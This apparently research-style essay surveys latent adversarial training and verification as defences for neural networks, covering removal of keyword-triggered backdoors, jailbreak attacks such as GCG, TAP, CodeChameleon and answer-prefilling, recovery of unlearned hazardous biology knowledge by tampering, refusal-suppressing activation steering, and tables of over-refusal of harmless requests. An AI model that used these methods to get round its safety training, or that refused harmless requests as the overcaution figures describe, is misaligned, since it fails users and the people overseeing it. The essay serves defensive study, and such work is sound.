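The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. When the adversary had no target, robustness was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and against attackers who write the start of the answer.

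Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors (also called trojans) from five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully after a secret keyword. They didn't use the keywords, but they knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. For one keyword, the average score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after the same training with LAT. Casper and colleagues got less consistent results with an untargeted adversary and backdoors that produced nonsense. Knowing the kind of harm may therefore have helped, although no experiment isolated its effect.

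Studies that use LAT to remove knowledge from a model have conflicting results. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU, a method that makes a model forget a subject by pushing the hidden states of relevant text towards a random vector. Adding LAT lowered scores on tests of hazardous biology and computer security, and made forgotten knowledge somewhat harder to restore. Across their unlearning methods, retraining on two examples closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model with LAT and 74.7% without it.

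*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the same combination on a different model and found no such benefit. With RMU alone, the model answered 26% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, about the rate of random guessing, and 57% after the most effective tampering attack. With LAT added, it answered 32% correctly before tampering and 64% after. Several of the researchers had developed targeted LAT, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation.

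### LAT among current defences

By 2025, researchers were using LAT as a standard baseline and adding it to other defences. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combines it with circuit breaking, which disrupts the hidden states that lead to harmful answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use LAT to stop models from repeating private data word for word. A model can still reveal the data by paraphrasing it, so they add a second model that checks every output and a third that rewrites the outputs the second one flags.

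*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares LAT with a method that adjusts selected features of the hidden state while the model is running. LAT reached a higher peak safety score on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, safety was similar but LAT reduced the model's usefulness more. Unlike LAT, the other method also lets people choose after training how much usefulness to trade for safety.

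LAT also needs a lot of data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) puts the requirement at more than 150,000 samples and reports comparable robustness with about a thousandth as many, by training a model on abstract personality traits.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that targeted LAT covers too few kinds of failure. Each search produces one perturbation, aimed at one fixed answer, while real attacks may disguise a request as fiction, as computer code or in another language. The paper's adversary searches for 64 directions at once. It adds each direction to the hidden states at layer 10 and records the average change this causes at layer 20. The search maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these changes.

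The nuclear norm is larger when the changes are large and point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 give a norm of √2, or about 1.41, if they point in the same direction, and 2 if they are perpendicular. In one comparison, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all of them, so the variety of the directions seems to matter more than their number.

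The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack columns give average harmfulness scores out of 100, and the last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused. TAP uses a language model to refine the request, and CodeChameleon disguises it as a coding task. ReFAT and Deep-Refusal remove the hidden-state direction associated with refusing and train the model to refuse anyway. DAT combines adversarial training with generated prompts.

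| Defence | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.79 | 21.20 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.54 | 7.82 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
| ReFAT | 5.66 | 9.09 | 18.73 | 29.87% |
| Deep-Refusal | 3.97 | 8.84 | 19.11 | 32.33% |
| DAT | 3.33 | 7.67 | 18.96 | 27.43% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2.15 | 6.28 | 8.32 | 19.52% |

Targeted LAT greatly reduced the harm from GCG and TAP but barely affected CodeChameleon, and it nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues retrained every defence with their own data and settings, so other versions of LAT may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, although those requests came from a different and probably easier set. Targeted LAT is still useful, but several newer methods match or beat it on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

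### Choosing a layer and a radius

In practice, researchers have kept only some of Jermyn's limits. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues cap the length of the perturbation, but they let the adversary change every number in the hidden state and act close to the output. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the adversary changed the hidden state after the last block of layers, where only averaging and one linear layer remained. For Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. The cap on length presumably stops the adversary from winning every time at layer 30.

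There is no settled rule for choosing a layer. Casper and colleagues had the best results with relatively early layers in language models, such as layer 4 of 32. *Deep Ignorance* uses every fifth layer from 5 to 30. He and colleagues found that their small defensive module generally didn't work in a late layer.

The radius varies even more. Duddu and He, like Sheshadri and colleagues, chose theirs by trying many settings. Chen and colleagues used perturbations of length 1.5 for Llama and Mistral but 15 for Qwen, a model of similar size. Their perturbations all have exactly the chosen length, so training covers only the surface of a ball. Lengths above 15 made Qwen slightly less robust and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

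Casper and colleagues concede that the radius is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. One reason is that the effect of a given radius depends on the scale of the hidden state. If we multiply all the outputs of f by 10 and have g divide them by 10 before doing anything else, the network computes the same function of its inputs, but a perturbation of length 6 now has the effect that one of length 0.6 had before. Since training changes f and g, a network could become more resistant to perturbations within a fixed radius simply by producing larger hidden states.

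### Hidden states outside the ball

Casper and colleagues suggest that LAT may help with "making stronger assurances of robustness in high-stakes applications", because latent attacks are a relaxation of input attacks. Latent attacks would be a relaxation if the adversary could add any vector. To imitate an input x′ while the network processes x, it would add δ = f(x′) − f(x), and the rest of the network would then run exactly as it does on x′.

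The limit on δ breaks the argument. The adversary can imitate x′ only if f(x′) lies within ε of the hidden state of some training example. A guarantee for every allowed input needs this to hold for all of them:

for every x′ in X, there is a training example xᵢ with ‖f(x′) − f(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ε

The containment condition requires the perturbation balls to include every reachable hidden state. When the adversary perturbs several layers, the condition only needs to hold at one of them, since the adversary can leave the others unperturbed. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can't produce every hidden state. This shows that the balls include unreachable states, but it doesn't show that they include every reachable one.

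The RSA switch illustrates the difference. Within a ball of radius 0.7 around u = 0, the score is at most 0.4. Every state in the ball passes, so there are no failures for training to correct. The published factors would set u to 1, which is outside the ball, and the model would fail.

For small changes to a picture, people can choose a radius that is provably large enough. If f never changes the hidden state by more than K times the change in the input, a ball of radius K·r around the original hidden state contains the hidden state of every picture within distance r of the original. On the small network, K is √2 because both hidden units rise together when x is above 0.5.

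Prompts don't form a small neighbourhood in this way. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse a heavily optimised attack yet comply with the same request in the past tense or in translation. They argue that this happens because adversarial training covers a local ball around each training prompt but too little of the variety of natural language. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own Llama 3 model, which complied when asked a friendly question about the history of a home-made weapon.

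The ball also excludes prompts of other lengths. A prompt's hidden state is a table with one row per token, so a ball around a 20-token prompt contains only tables with 20 rows. Many attacks add text to a request, and the hidden state of the longer prompt is outside the ball at any radius. Perturbing the shorter prompt's hidden state may cause the same failure, and training against that perturbation may help with the longer prompt, but only if the training generalises beyond the ball.

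Increasing the radius can also train the model to refuse harmless requests. LAT for jailbreaks teaches the model to refuse throughout the ball around each harmful request. If the ball is wide enough to include the hidden state of a harmless request of the same length, the model is trained to refuse there too. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues saw more refusals at larger radii. A score that depends only on the output, such as whether the text contains bomb-making instructions, would avoid this problem, because the model could then answer the harmless request normally.

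DAT perturbs the vectors representing the words. Hu and colleagues set its radius to infinity to have one fewer setting to tune. This removes the limit on the perturbation's length, but the number of gradient steps still limits the attack, so in practice the adversary examines only a few points near each prompt.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) comes closest to an argument for the ball. It studies simplified transformers with linear attention, which learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and trains them against perturbed word vectors. It proves a bound on their error under attack that improves as the training radius grows. This is a reason to expect such training to help against altered prompts, but it doesn't provide a radius that contains every change prompts can cause in a full language model.

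DAT tries to improve coverage by generating new prompts for each harmful answer with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from an answer to prompts that might produce it. Hu and colleagues prove that the average loss on generated prompts is within 2Mη of the average on real ones. Here M is an upper bound on the absolute value of the loss after the worst local perturbation, and η is an upper bound on the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts.

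With M = 1 and η = 0.01, the two averages differ by at most 0.02. But a prompt that accounts for one in a million real prompts could be missing from the generated ones without violating the assumption. If the model fails on it, the average barely changes, while the worst-case value could be far above the threshold.

### The unknown maximum inside the ball

Even if the balls did contain every reachable state, LAT wouldn't establish that the network behaves well throughout them. Its gradient searches give only lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and the searches are short. *Deep Ignorance* takes 4 steps for each training update, and He and colleagues take 8. Duddu and He describe LAT as training against worst-case perturbations. That is the objective, but the search isn't guaranteed to find those perturbations.

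The search can fail on the kind of switch that motivated LAT. If we widen the ball around u = 0 to radius 1, it includes the failing state u = 1. But the score ReLU(2u − 1) is flat at u = 0, so the search gets stuck there, as it did on the small network. Random starting points helped on that network, but they don't help much in a large hidden state. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a random vector of length 1 typically changes each of them by about 1/64, and the gradient is zero until u exceeds 0.5. Language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, so the gradient is seldom exactly zero, but it may be small or lead the search somewhere other than the failing state.

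The maximum is easy to calculate when only averaging and a linear layer follow the perturbed state, as in the ResNet-50 experiment. The difference between two class outputs then changes linearly with δ, so its maximum over the ball is its value at δ = 0 plus ε times the length of its gradient, as on the small network. This calculation could certify the whole ball at that layer, but the certificate would not cover pictures whose hidden states lie outside the ball. When the adversary perturbs an early layer of a language model, dozens of nonlinear layers follow, and no current verifier can give a useful bound through all of them.

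### Latent attacks as stress tests

"Assurance" can also mean evidence that falls short of proof. Che and colleagues propose testing models with attacks that change their hidden states or weights as well as with prompts, and compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. The comparison holds only in part, because a floor that supports ten tonnes will normally support five, but a network that resists a latent attack may still fail on a prompt whose hidden state the attack never reached.

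They therefore tested whether tampering attacks predict the success of other attacks. They used eight methods to train models to forget hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The success of latent attacks correlated with that of the best prompt attack on each model, so a latent attack can help an evaluator decide which models need closer scrutiny. Fine-tuning attacks, which change the weights, gave the conservative estimates because they recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attacks did. But these results come from 65 versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, and a new kind of prompt attack could be an exception to this pattern.

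## Where enlarging the domain and bounding the function are one operation

Whether a relaxation changes what the adversary may choose or what the network computes depends on how we write the problem. If the adversary chooses every number inside the network as well as the input, convex verification only enlarges the set the adversary chooses from.

### Choosing the whole list of activations

Salman and colleagues write the verification problem with the input, every weighted sum and every hidden state as variables, and the network's equations as constraints on them. In effect, the adversary chooses a value for every variable. As long as the equations hold, the values it chooses must together match a real run of the network.

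On the small network with two hidden units, a list is (x, h₁, h₂) and its score is h₁ − 2h₂. The best real list is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which scores V = 0.5. The triangle relaxation replaces the two ReLU equations with inequalities, so the adversary can also submit (0.5, 0.75, 0), which scores 0.75. The relaxation enlarges the set of permitted lists without changing the score formula, which is clause (i) of the optimiser's definition.

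To read the same calculation as a function relaxation, fix x and take the highest score of any permitted list that begins with x:

s′(x) = (x + 1)/2 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

This is never lower than s(x), as clause (ii) requires, and its maximum over X is again 0.75. Maximising over x and the hidden values together, as in the first reading, gives the same answer as maximising over the hidden values first and then over x, as in the second.

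The conversion works as long as every relaxed list begins with an allowed input. A larger input range such as [−1, 2] adds lists that begin with inputs outside X, so it can't naturally be interpreted as raising the score on X.

LAT also loosens an equation, by letting the hidden state differ from f(x) by a vector δ of limited length. But it keeps x fixed at a training example, so its ball can miss reachable states. If the adversary could choose x as well as δ, the set would include every real run at any radius, because δ could be zero. On the small network with a radius of 0.2, the maximum would rise from 0.447 to 0.5 + 0.447 = 0.947, which is a sound upper bound on V. However, the adversary would have to search over real inputs again, and LAT is appealing because it avoids that search.

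### A latent adversary's domain with containment built in

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, construct a set that contains all the hidden values allowed inputs can produce, without searching over those inputs. They start from the adversarial polytope, the set of all final-layer values that allowed changes to an input can produce. It is usually not convex, so they enclose it in a larger convex region by replacing each ReLU equation with its triangle. If no point in the larger region changes the classifier's answer, no allowed input does either.

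For the small network, the triangle constraints allow exactly the hidden states (h₁, h₂) in the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0.75, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.25). The reachable states form two line segments inside it, one from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and the other from there to (1, 0.5). A latent adversary confined to the quadrilateral can score at most 0.75, compared with 1 over the interval box and 1.25 over the smallest ball that contains every reachable state.

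Requiring the region to be convex adds no slack here. The smallest convex region that holds the reachable states is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the highest score in it is exactly 0.5. The same holds for any network whose score is linear in its last hidden state, because a linear function reaches its maximum over a convex region at a corner, and the corners of the smallest such region are all reachable. The slack comes from not knowing that smallest region, and finding it is as hard as finding V for every linear score.

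Wong and Kolter then train the network to make the worst-case loss over their region small. This is the same two-level problem as in LAT, but LAT searches for the inner maximum from below, while Wong and Kolter use a dual solution to bound it from above. For one digit classifier, they proved that the test error stays below 5.8% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

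Their region also changes with the network during training. A network can weaken a LAT adversary with a fixed radius by producing larger hidden states. But if a layer's outputs grow tenfold, the proved ranges of the next layer's inputs grow too unless the weights compensate, so the region grows along with the reachable states.

A ball with a provably large enough radius also contains every reachable state, but Wong and Kolter found that layer-by-layer bounds of this kind are typically many orders of magnitude worse than their own.

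### More attacks, shorter proofs

In 2018 Christiano described verification in general as a way of giving the adversary more attacks. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary looks for an input on which the system behaves badly. The matching proof of safety, or dual, is a list of every input with a check that the system behaves well on it. For a small colour picture, that list could have 17^3072 entries. The adversary's search is also hard because it may have to go through the same entries. Christiano imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so doubling the search time finds only one more.

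A shorter proof can't check each input separately, so it has to rely on facts that all of them share. The bound of 0.75 on the small network needs only three such facts:

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

x − 0.5 ≤ h₂

0 ≤ h₂

Adding the first inequality, ½ times the second and 3/2 times the third cancels the terms in x and leaves h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0.75. This proof covers infinitely many inputs. It also covers every list that satisfies the three inequalities but that no input produces, because it uses nothing else about the network. An adversary trying to defeat proofs of this kind may therefore submit any list that satisfies the inequalities. The interval proof is shorter, but it uses only h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≥ 0. These allow the list with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the bound rises to 1.

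Christiano gave three examples of proof systems and the attacks that go with them.

By Gödel's completeness theorem, a first-order safety claim can be proved from a set of axioms exactly when it holds in every structure that satisfies them. The adversary therefore looks for any structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. Consider a program that misbehaves on a number n exactly when n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the usual axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, no such number exists and the program is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, its safety then can't be proved from those axioms, so some structure satisfies them all and contains a relaxed attack, which is an extra element beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on that passes for such an encoding.

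Christiano noted that this relaxation matters only in the infinite case. When a network has finitely many inputs, axioms can specify all of them and rule out any others. The relaxation then doesn't make the adversary's search easier, and weaker proof systems help more.

Sum-of-squares proofs use the fact that a square is never negative. Suppose a system has three switches, each set to 1 or −1, and its score is

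−(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)

Two of the three switches always agree, so the true maximum is 1. Expanding (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² ≥ 0 gives 3 + 2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) ≥ 0, so the score is at most 1.5.

The matching attack is a pseudodistribution, which assigns averages to the switches and their products without requiring that any real mixture of settings produce them. The adversary claims that each switch averages 0 and each product of two different switches averages −½. These averages pass the only test available in this proof system, which is that the square of any weighted sum of the switches and a constant must have a non-negative average. They give a score of 1.5, although no real mixture of settings can average more than 1.

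A stronger system also permits squares of expressions that contain products. Since each switch squares to 1,

(1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)² = 4(1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)

The left side is never negative, so the score is at most 1, and this bound is exact. The adversary's averages now fail the test because they would make the right side −2. Stronger proofs therefore leave the adversary fewer attacks, but these proofs also have many more terms for larger problems.

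In Christiano's last example, linear programming, the adversary attacks an extrapolation of the network. The small network never produces the hidden state (0.75, 0), but the formula h₁ − 2h₂ still gives that state a score, which the adversary can use.

### A judge for attacks that are not inputs

All three proof systems need a score that someone can write as a formula. Christiano suggested that this view might avoid the need for a specification. Developers would take an external judge of catastrophes, extend it to cover the relaxed attacks, and train an adversary against the extended judge.

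A judge can recognise harm by reading an input and the system's response, but a relaxed attack may have neither. Nobody can immediately tell whether a set of averages that no real mixture produces is catastrophic. The pseudo-inputs in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* are easier to judge because they describe situations in words.

If the relaxed attacks include every real input and the extended judge keeps its old verdicts on those inputs, both clauses of the optimiser's definition hold, so the highest relaxed score is at least V. We still need a proved upper bound on that score. The three-line proof above worked because the score was an expression that we could add to inequalities. We can't do that with a person's judgement, and a learned judge is a neural network that a verifier would have to bound together with the system.

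Christiano therefore expected the dual to take on a statistical meaning and no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense, but he did not specify that meaning. It could plausibly be an estimate of the probability of failure, with some reason to expect the estimate to be accurate for that kind of network. This would support a claim about risk, but the estimate could still be wrong for a particular network.

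A reader objected that verifiers assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, while a human judge can be consulted only sparingly, and that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Christiano replied that verification might add little work if the property is easy to satisfy and the system's ordinary task is hard. Certified image classifiers give some reason to doubt this, since training for certification at 8/255 leaves ordinary accuracy at about 57%. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because keeping the same answer under every small change to a picture may be harder than avoiding catastrophes.

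### Estimates in place of bounds

ARC's layer-by-layer estimates of failure probability are statistical in this sense. They also face the problem of unreachable states, with worse consequences than in verification.

In an example from ARC's 2024 essay, the first layer computes h(x), a yes-or-no function that looks random and is "yes" for half of all inputs. It passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But an estimator that can't account for how h(x) depends on x treats the two answers as independent coin flips, and estimates the probability that the output is 1 as ½.

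The estimate is half the true probability if failure means an output of 1, and ½ if failure means an output of 0, which never happens. An interval verifier that loses the same information lets the two answers vary separately and gives an upper bound of 1 on the failure probability, which is useless but true in both cases. Including unreachable states can only loosen an upper bound, but it can make an estimate too high or too low.

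Ruling out unreachable states doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on just one of N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. ARC considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of how often the function outputs 1. But an estimator restricted to reachable states gives the exact answer for some distribution of inputs, so it can report a positive number only if the special input exists. Since checking this is infeasible, it must usually report 0. ARC therefore suspects that good estimates will come from summaries, such as averages, that may not match any real distribution, and cites the sum-of-squares method as an example of what this might look like.

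Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a test of estimating how often a small transformer's top choice for the next token is a particular rare one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same problem for true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for real inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so they gave an estimate of zero. An earlier method that recombines parts of observed hidden states as if they were independent avoids zero estimates but tends to overestimate.

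Their own method fits a probability distribution to the model's last hidden state and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in a million, it could find the level that a tenth of the sampled states exceed, draw new samples above that level, and continue for six rounds in total. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the recombination method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a model with two. If underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better, because its errors tend to be overestimates.

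Neither method gives an upper bound. Even if a method tends to overestimate known token probabilities, it may not overestimate the unknown probability of a failure. Parulekar and Liu point out that the ideal form of their kind of sampling is correct on average, but only for the distribution it samples from. If the fitted distribution gives too little weight to states that real prompts produce, the estimate can be too low, much as LAT can miss a failure when its ball leaves out reachable states.

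ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how using a network's structure could make it possible to estimate probabilities with far less computation. Suppose an analysis of the network shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. About three million samples are then enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives the probability of the catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

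The same essay conjectures a "matching sampling principle": given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, some estimator that uses it should do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation, on average over a range of questions. This is a weak guarantee for rare events, because a million samples estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ with a typical error of about 10⁻¹², a million times the probability itself. ARC expects to do much better on trained networks because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

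In 2025 ARC reported progress towards matching sampling on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than comparable sampling could detect. Training creates patterns that the algorithm doesn't track, so it doesn't yet work on trained networks.

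*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC's estimates typically chain together many approximations that may have no rigorous justification, such as treating two quantities as independent. When an approximation fails, ARC hopes to find the structure responsible and supply it to the estimator as advice. ARC plans to do this by watching the network train, because the structure could be too well hidden in a finished network for anyone to recover. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimated in *returning to arc* that it had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

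### Searching inside the verifier's region

Estimates give up the proof, whereas COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), the method in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020), keeps it but leaves it until the end of training. In each round, a verifier computes a convex region that contains everything the network can produce, and an adversary searches that region for points that make the verification fail. Training then adjusts the network to behave well at those points.

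In the small network, the region limits how far the search can go. PGD starts at the hidden state (0, 0) in the quadrilateral and takes steps of 0.1 in each coordinate. After three steps it is at (0.3, 0), with a score of 0.3. After eight it reaches the corner (0.75, 0) and cannot go further. In the interval box, the same search reached a score of 1.

The score after three steps is below V, so a low result during training still proves nothing. In this example the final score of 0.75 equals the maximum over the region, but we know that from the three-line proof, not from the search. When more nonlinear layers follow the region, the search can also get stuck well below the maximum.

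On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, Balunovic and Vechev's network classified 78.4% of the test pictures correctly and had certified robustness of 60.5% against changes of up to 2/255. The best concurrent results were 71.5% and 54.0%. The certificates apply to the finished network, so a poor training search would not make them less valid. The networks Kaulen trained for the 2026 verification competition reach 66.04% in the same setting, so COLT's 60.5% is no longer the best, but it isn't far behind.

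### Word substitutions

In text, a search and a proof can use exactly the same set. Suppose an attacker may replace any word in a 20-word sentence with one of four listed synonyms. Counting the original word, each position has five choices, so there are 5²⁰ possible sentences, or about 95 trillion. A certified defence looks up the vectors for the five choices at each position and encloses them in a convex set, usually a box. It then propagates interval bounds through the classifier. If the bound on the score is below the threshold, none of the 95 trillion sentences changes the answer.

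Containment is easy to prove here because the list of allowed words is finite and we can check that the box includes each one. But the box is again loose. Suppose three words have the vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the first unit of the network adds the two coordinates. No word gives more than 2, but the box extends to (2, 2), where the sum is 4. The smallest convex set containing the words is the triangle with these vectors as its corners, where the sum is at most 2.

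Even the triangle contains points that aren't words. The point (1, 0) is halfway between the first word and the second. A network that computes 1 − |v₁ − 1| from the first coordinate v₁ outputs 1 there and 0 at all three words.

An adversary can search the triangle by adjusting how much of each word goes into the mixture, and training can use the points it finds. This search covers every allowed word and follows gradients smoothly, unlike a search over separate words. But if it finds no failure, it has only shown that the points it tried are harmless. Interval propagation over the looser box can prove that every listed substitution is harmless, if the bound is tight enough. The bound was never tight enough for the Mamba classifier in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, which had no certified training.

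Both methods cover only the listed substitutions, so they don't cover a rephrasing that adds a word or changes the word order. Casadio and colleagues found the same limitation with balls around sentences.

### Surrogates that do not enclose

Replacing the network's computation doesn't always produce a function relaxation. To speed up LAT, He and colleagues run the adversary's search on a surrogate, a copy of the language model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. They then train the full model with the resulting perturbation applied. Using the surrogate saves about 20% of the computation in each training step.

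The surrogate's score can be higher or lower than the real one. If we remove the second hidden unit of the small network, the score becomes ReLU(x), which has a maximum of 1 at x = 1, where the real score is 0. If we remove the first unit instead, the maximum is 0, and the real failure at x = 0.5 disappears when T is 0.48. A proved upper bound of 0 on this surrogate's score would be correct but would imply nothing about the original network.

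The rule for choosing neurons can also miss those that respond only to rare triggers. He et al. run the model on a small set of clean training examples, multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and add up the absolute values of the products. They keep the neurons with the largest totals. A neuron that responds only to the factors of RSA-2048 would have an activation of about zero on every clean example, so its total would be near zero and the surrogate would probably omit it, even though it is the switch LAT is meant to find.

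This does no harm to the validity of the attack. Whatever perturbation the surrogate suggests, the full model determines the loss that it causes, so a bad suggestion only wastes a training step. An attack can therefore use any approximation, however crude. A certificate can't, unless someone also proves how wrong the approximation might be. If the surrogate's score is within e of the real score on every allowed input, and U is a proved upper bound on the surrogate's score over a set that contains those inputs, then

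V ≤ U + e

Ladner and Althoff certify how far each real layer can differ from its interpretable replacement, which is a step towards such an e. Once e is proved, the surrogate becomes a function relaxation, because its score plus e is never below the real score. In terms of lists, it becomes a domain relaxation whose adversary may misstate the final score by up to e. Either way, the guarantee requires a proof that the relaxed problem includes every real run and a proved upper bound on the relaxed problem's maximum.

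## What to do with a failure found only in the relaxed problem

On the small network with two hidden units, the triangle relaxation's score of 0.75 at x = 0.5 is a spurious failure when T = 0.6, since the worst-case value V is only 0.5. On a large network nobody knows V, so a relaxed failure may or may not be real. People can look for a real input that reproduces it, tighten the relaxation until it shows whether the failure is real, or train the network until the failure goes away.

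### Looking for a real input

In convex verification, the first check takes very little compute. Every relaxed solution includes an allowed input, so a verifier can run the real network on it, as the method in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) does. On the small network, this run gives 0.5. With T = 0.6, that shows the network is safe at x = 0.5 but not whether it is safe at any other input. If T were 0.48, the same run would prove the network unsafe.

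A latent adversary supplies only a hidden state, so someone would have to find a prompt that produces it. Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt can produce the hidden states that result from activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to one layer's hidden states at every token of the prompt and the answer.

Mishra and colleagues' argument relies on text being discrete. A model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces one state at a given position, so the reachable states are a finite set of points in a continuous space. Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state, and Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to steered states. "Almost surely" means that the probability of a match is zero when the network's initial parameters are drawn at random, and it stays zero through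 ordinary training. The result covers random vectors and the usual kind of steering vector, which is the average state on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Someone could construct a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would then almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to find matching prompts for three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. One steering vector suppressed refusals and another produced an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. They first used SipIt, an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt one position at a time by trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one whose state matches. SipIt recovered the original prompt from ordinary states in all three models, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model. When they instead took the nearest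 token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. The second test dropped this assumption by putting 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

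### What an unreachable state is evidence of

The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it applies to a steering vector of any length, even one too short to change a single word of the answer. Suppose the small network accepts only multiples of 0.01 as inputs, and T is 0.48. No input produces the hidden state (0.496, 0), which fails with a score of 0.496, but the inputs 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 all fail too. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states come to natural ones for future work.

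The proof also assumes exact real numbers. A state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take at most 2^65,536 values, or about 10^19,728. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^20,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a rounded state at the last position. In a rounded network, then, we can't rule out that a prompt reaches a particular steered state just because prompts are discrete, though this count doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover rounding, though a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar results in their tests.

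A prompt can also cause the same behaviour through a different state, as the 64 examples did. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows how this can happen inside one attention head. The head outputs a weighted average of values, one from each token. Suppose a token has weight 1 and value 0, and we add a prompt token with weight 3 and value 4. Together they contribute 12 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. If we instead give the first token weight 4 and value 3, and add nothing, the head's output is the same. Zhu and Zhu prove that under mild conditions a suitable alteration exists, with the rest of the context held fixed. They don't extend this to a whole model, but their result shows that an altered state can have the effect of a real prompt even if no prompt produces that state.

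Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces the answer to begin with "Here". They used 572 harmful requests and counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model after LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The second row doesn't show that the failures left after latent adversarial training (LAT) are all spurious, because it contains only one attack on real inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues, who developed this kind of LAT, also found that their own Llama 3 model complied with a friendly question about a home-made weapon. A failure at a state that no prompt can produce is weak evidence that some prompt causes the same failure, and the state being unreachable is not evidence that the model is safe.

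Distance gives more information than reachability. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered models towards a task such as translation. They compared the steering vector with the natural change in the hidden state when a prompt's examples demonstrate the task correctly instead of being shuffled. The vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At full length, it had 54% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's states into all the remaining layers in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. Shortened to the natural length, it had less than 2% of that effect. They tested one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there.

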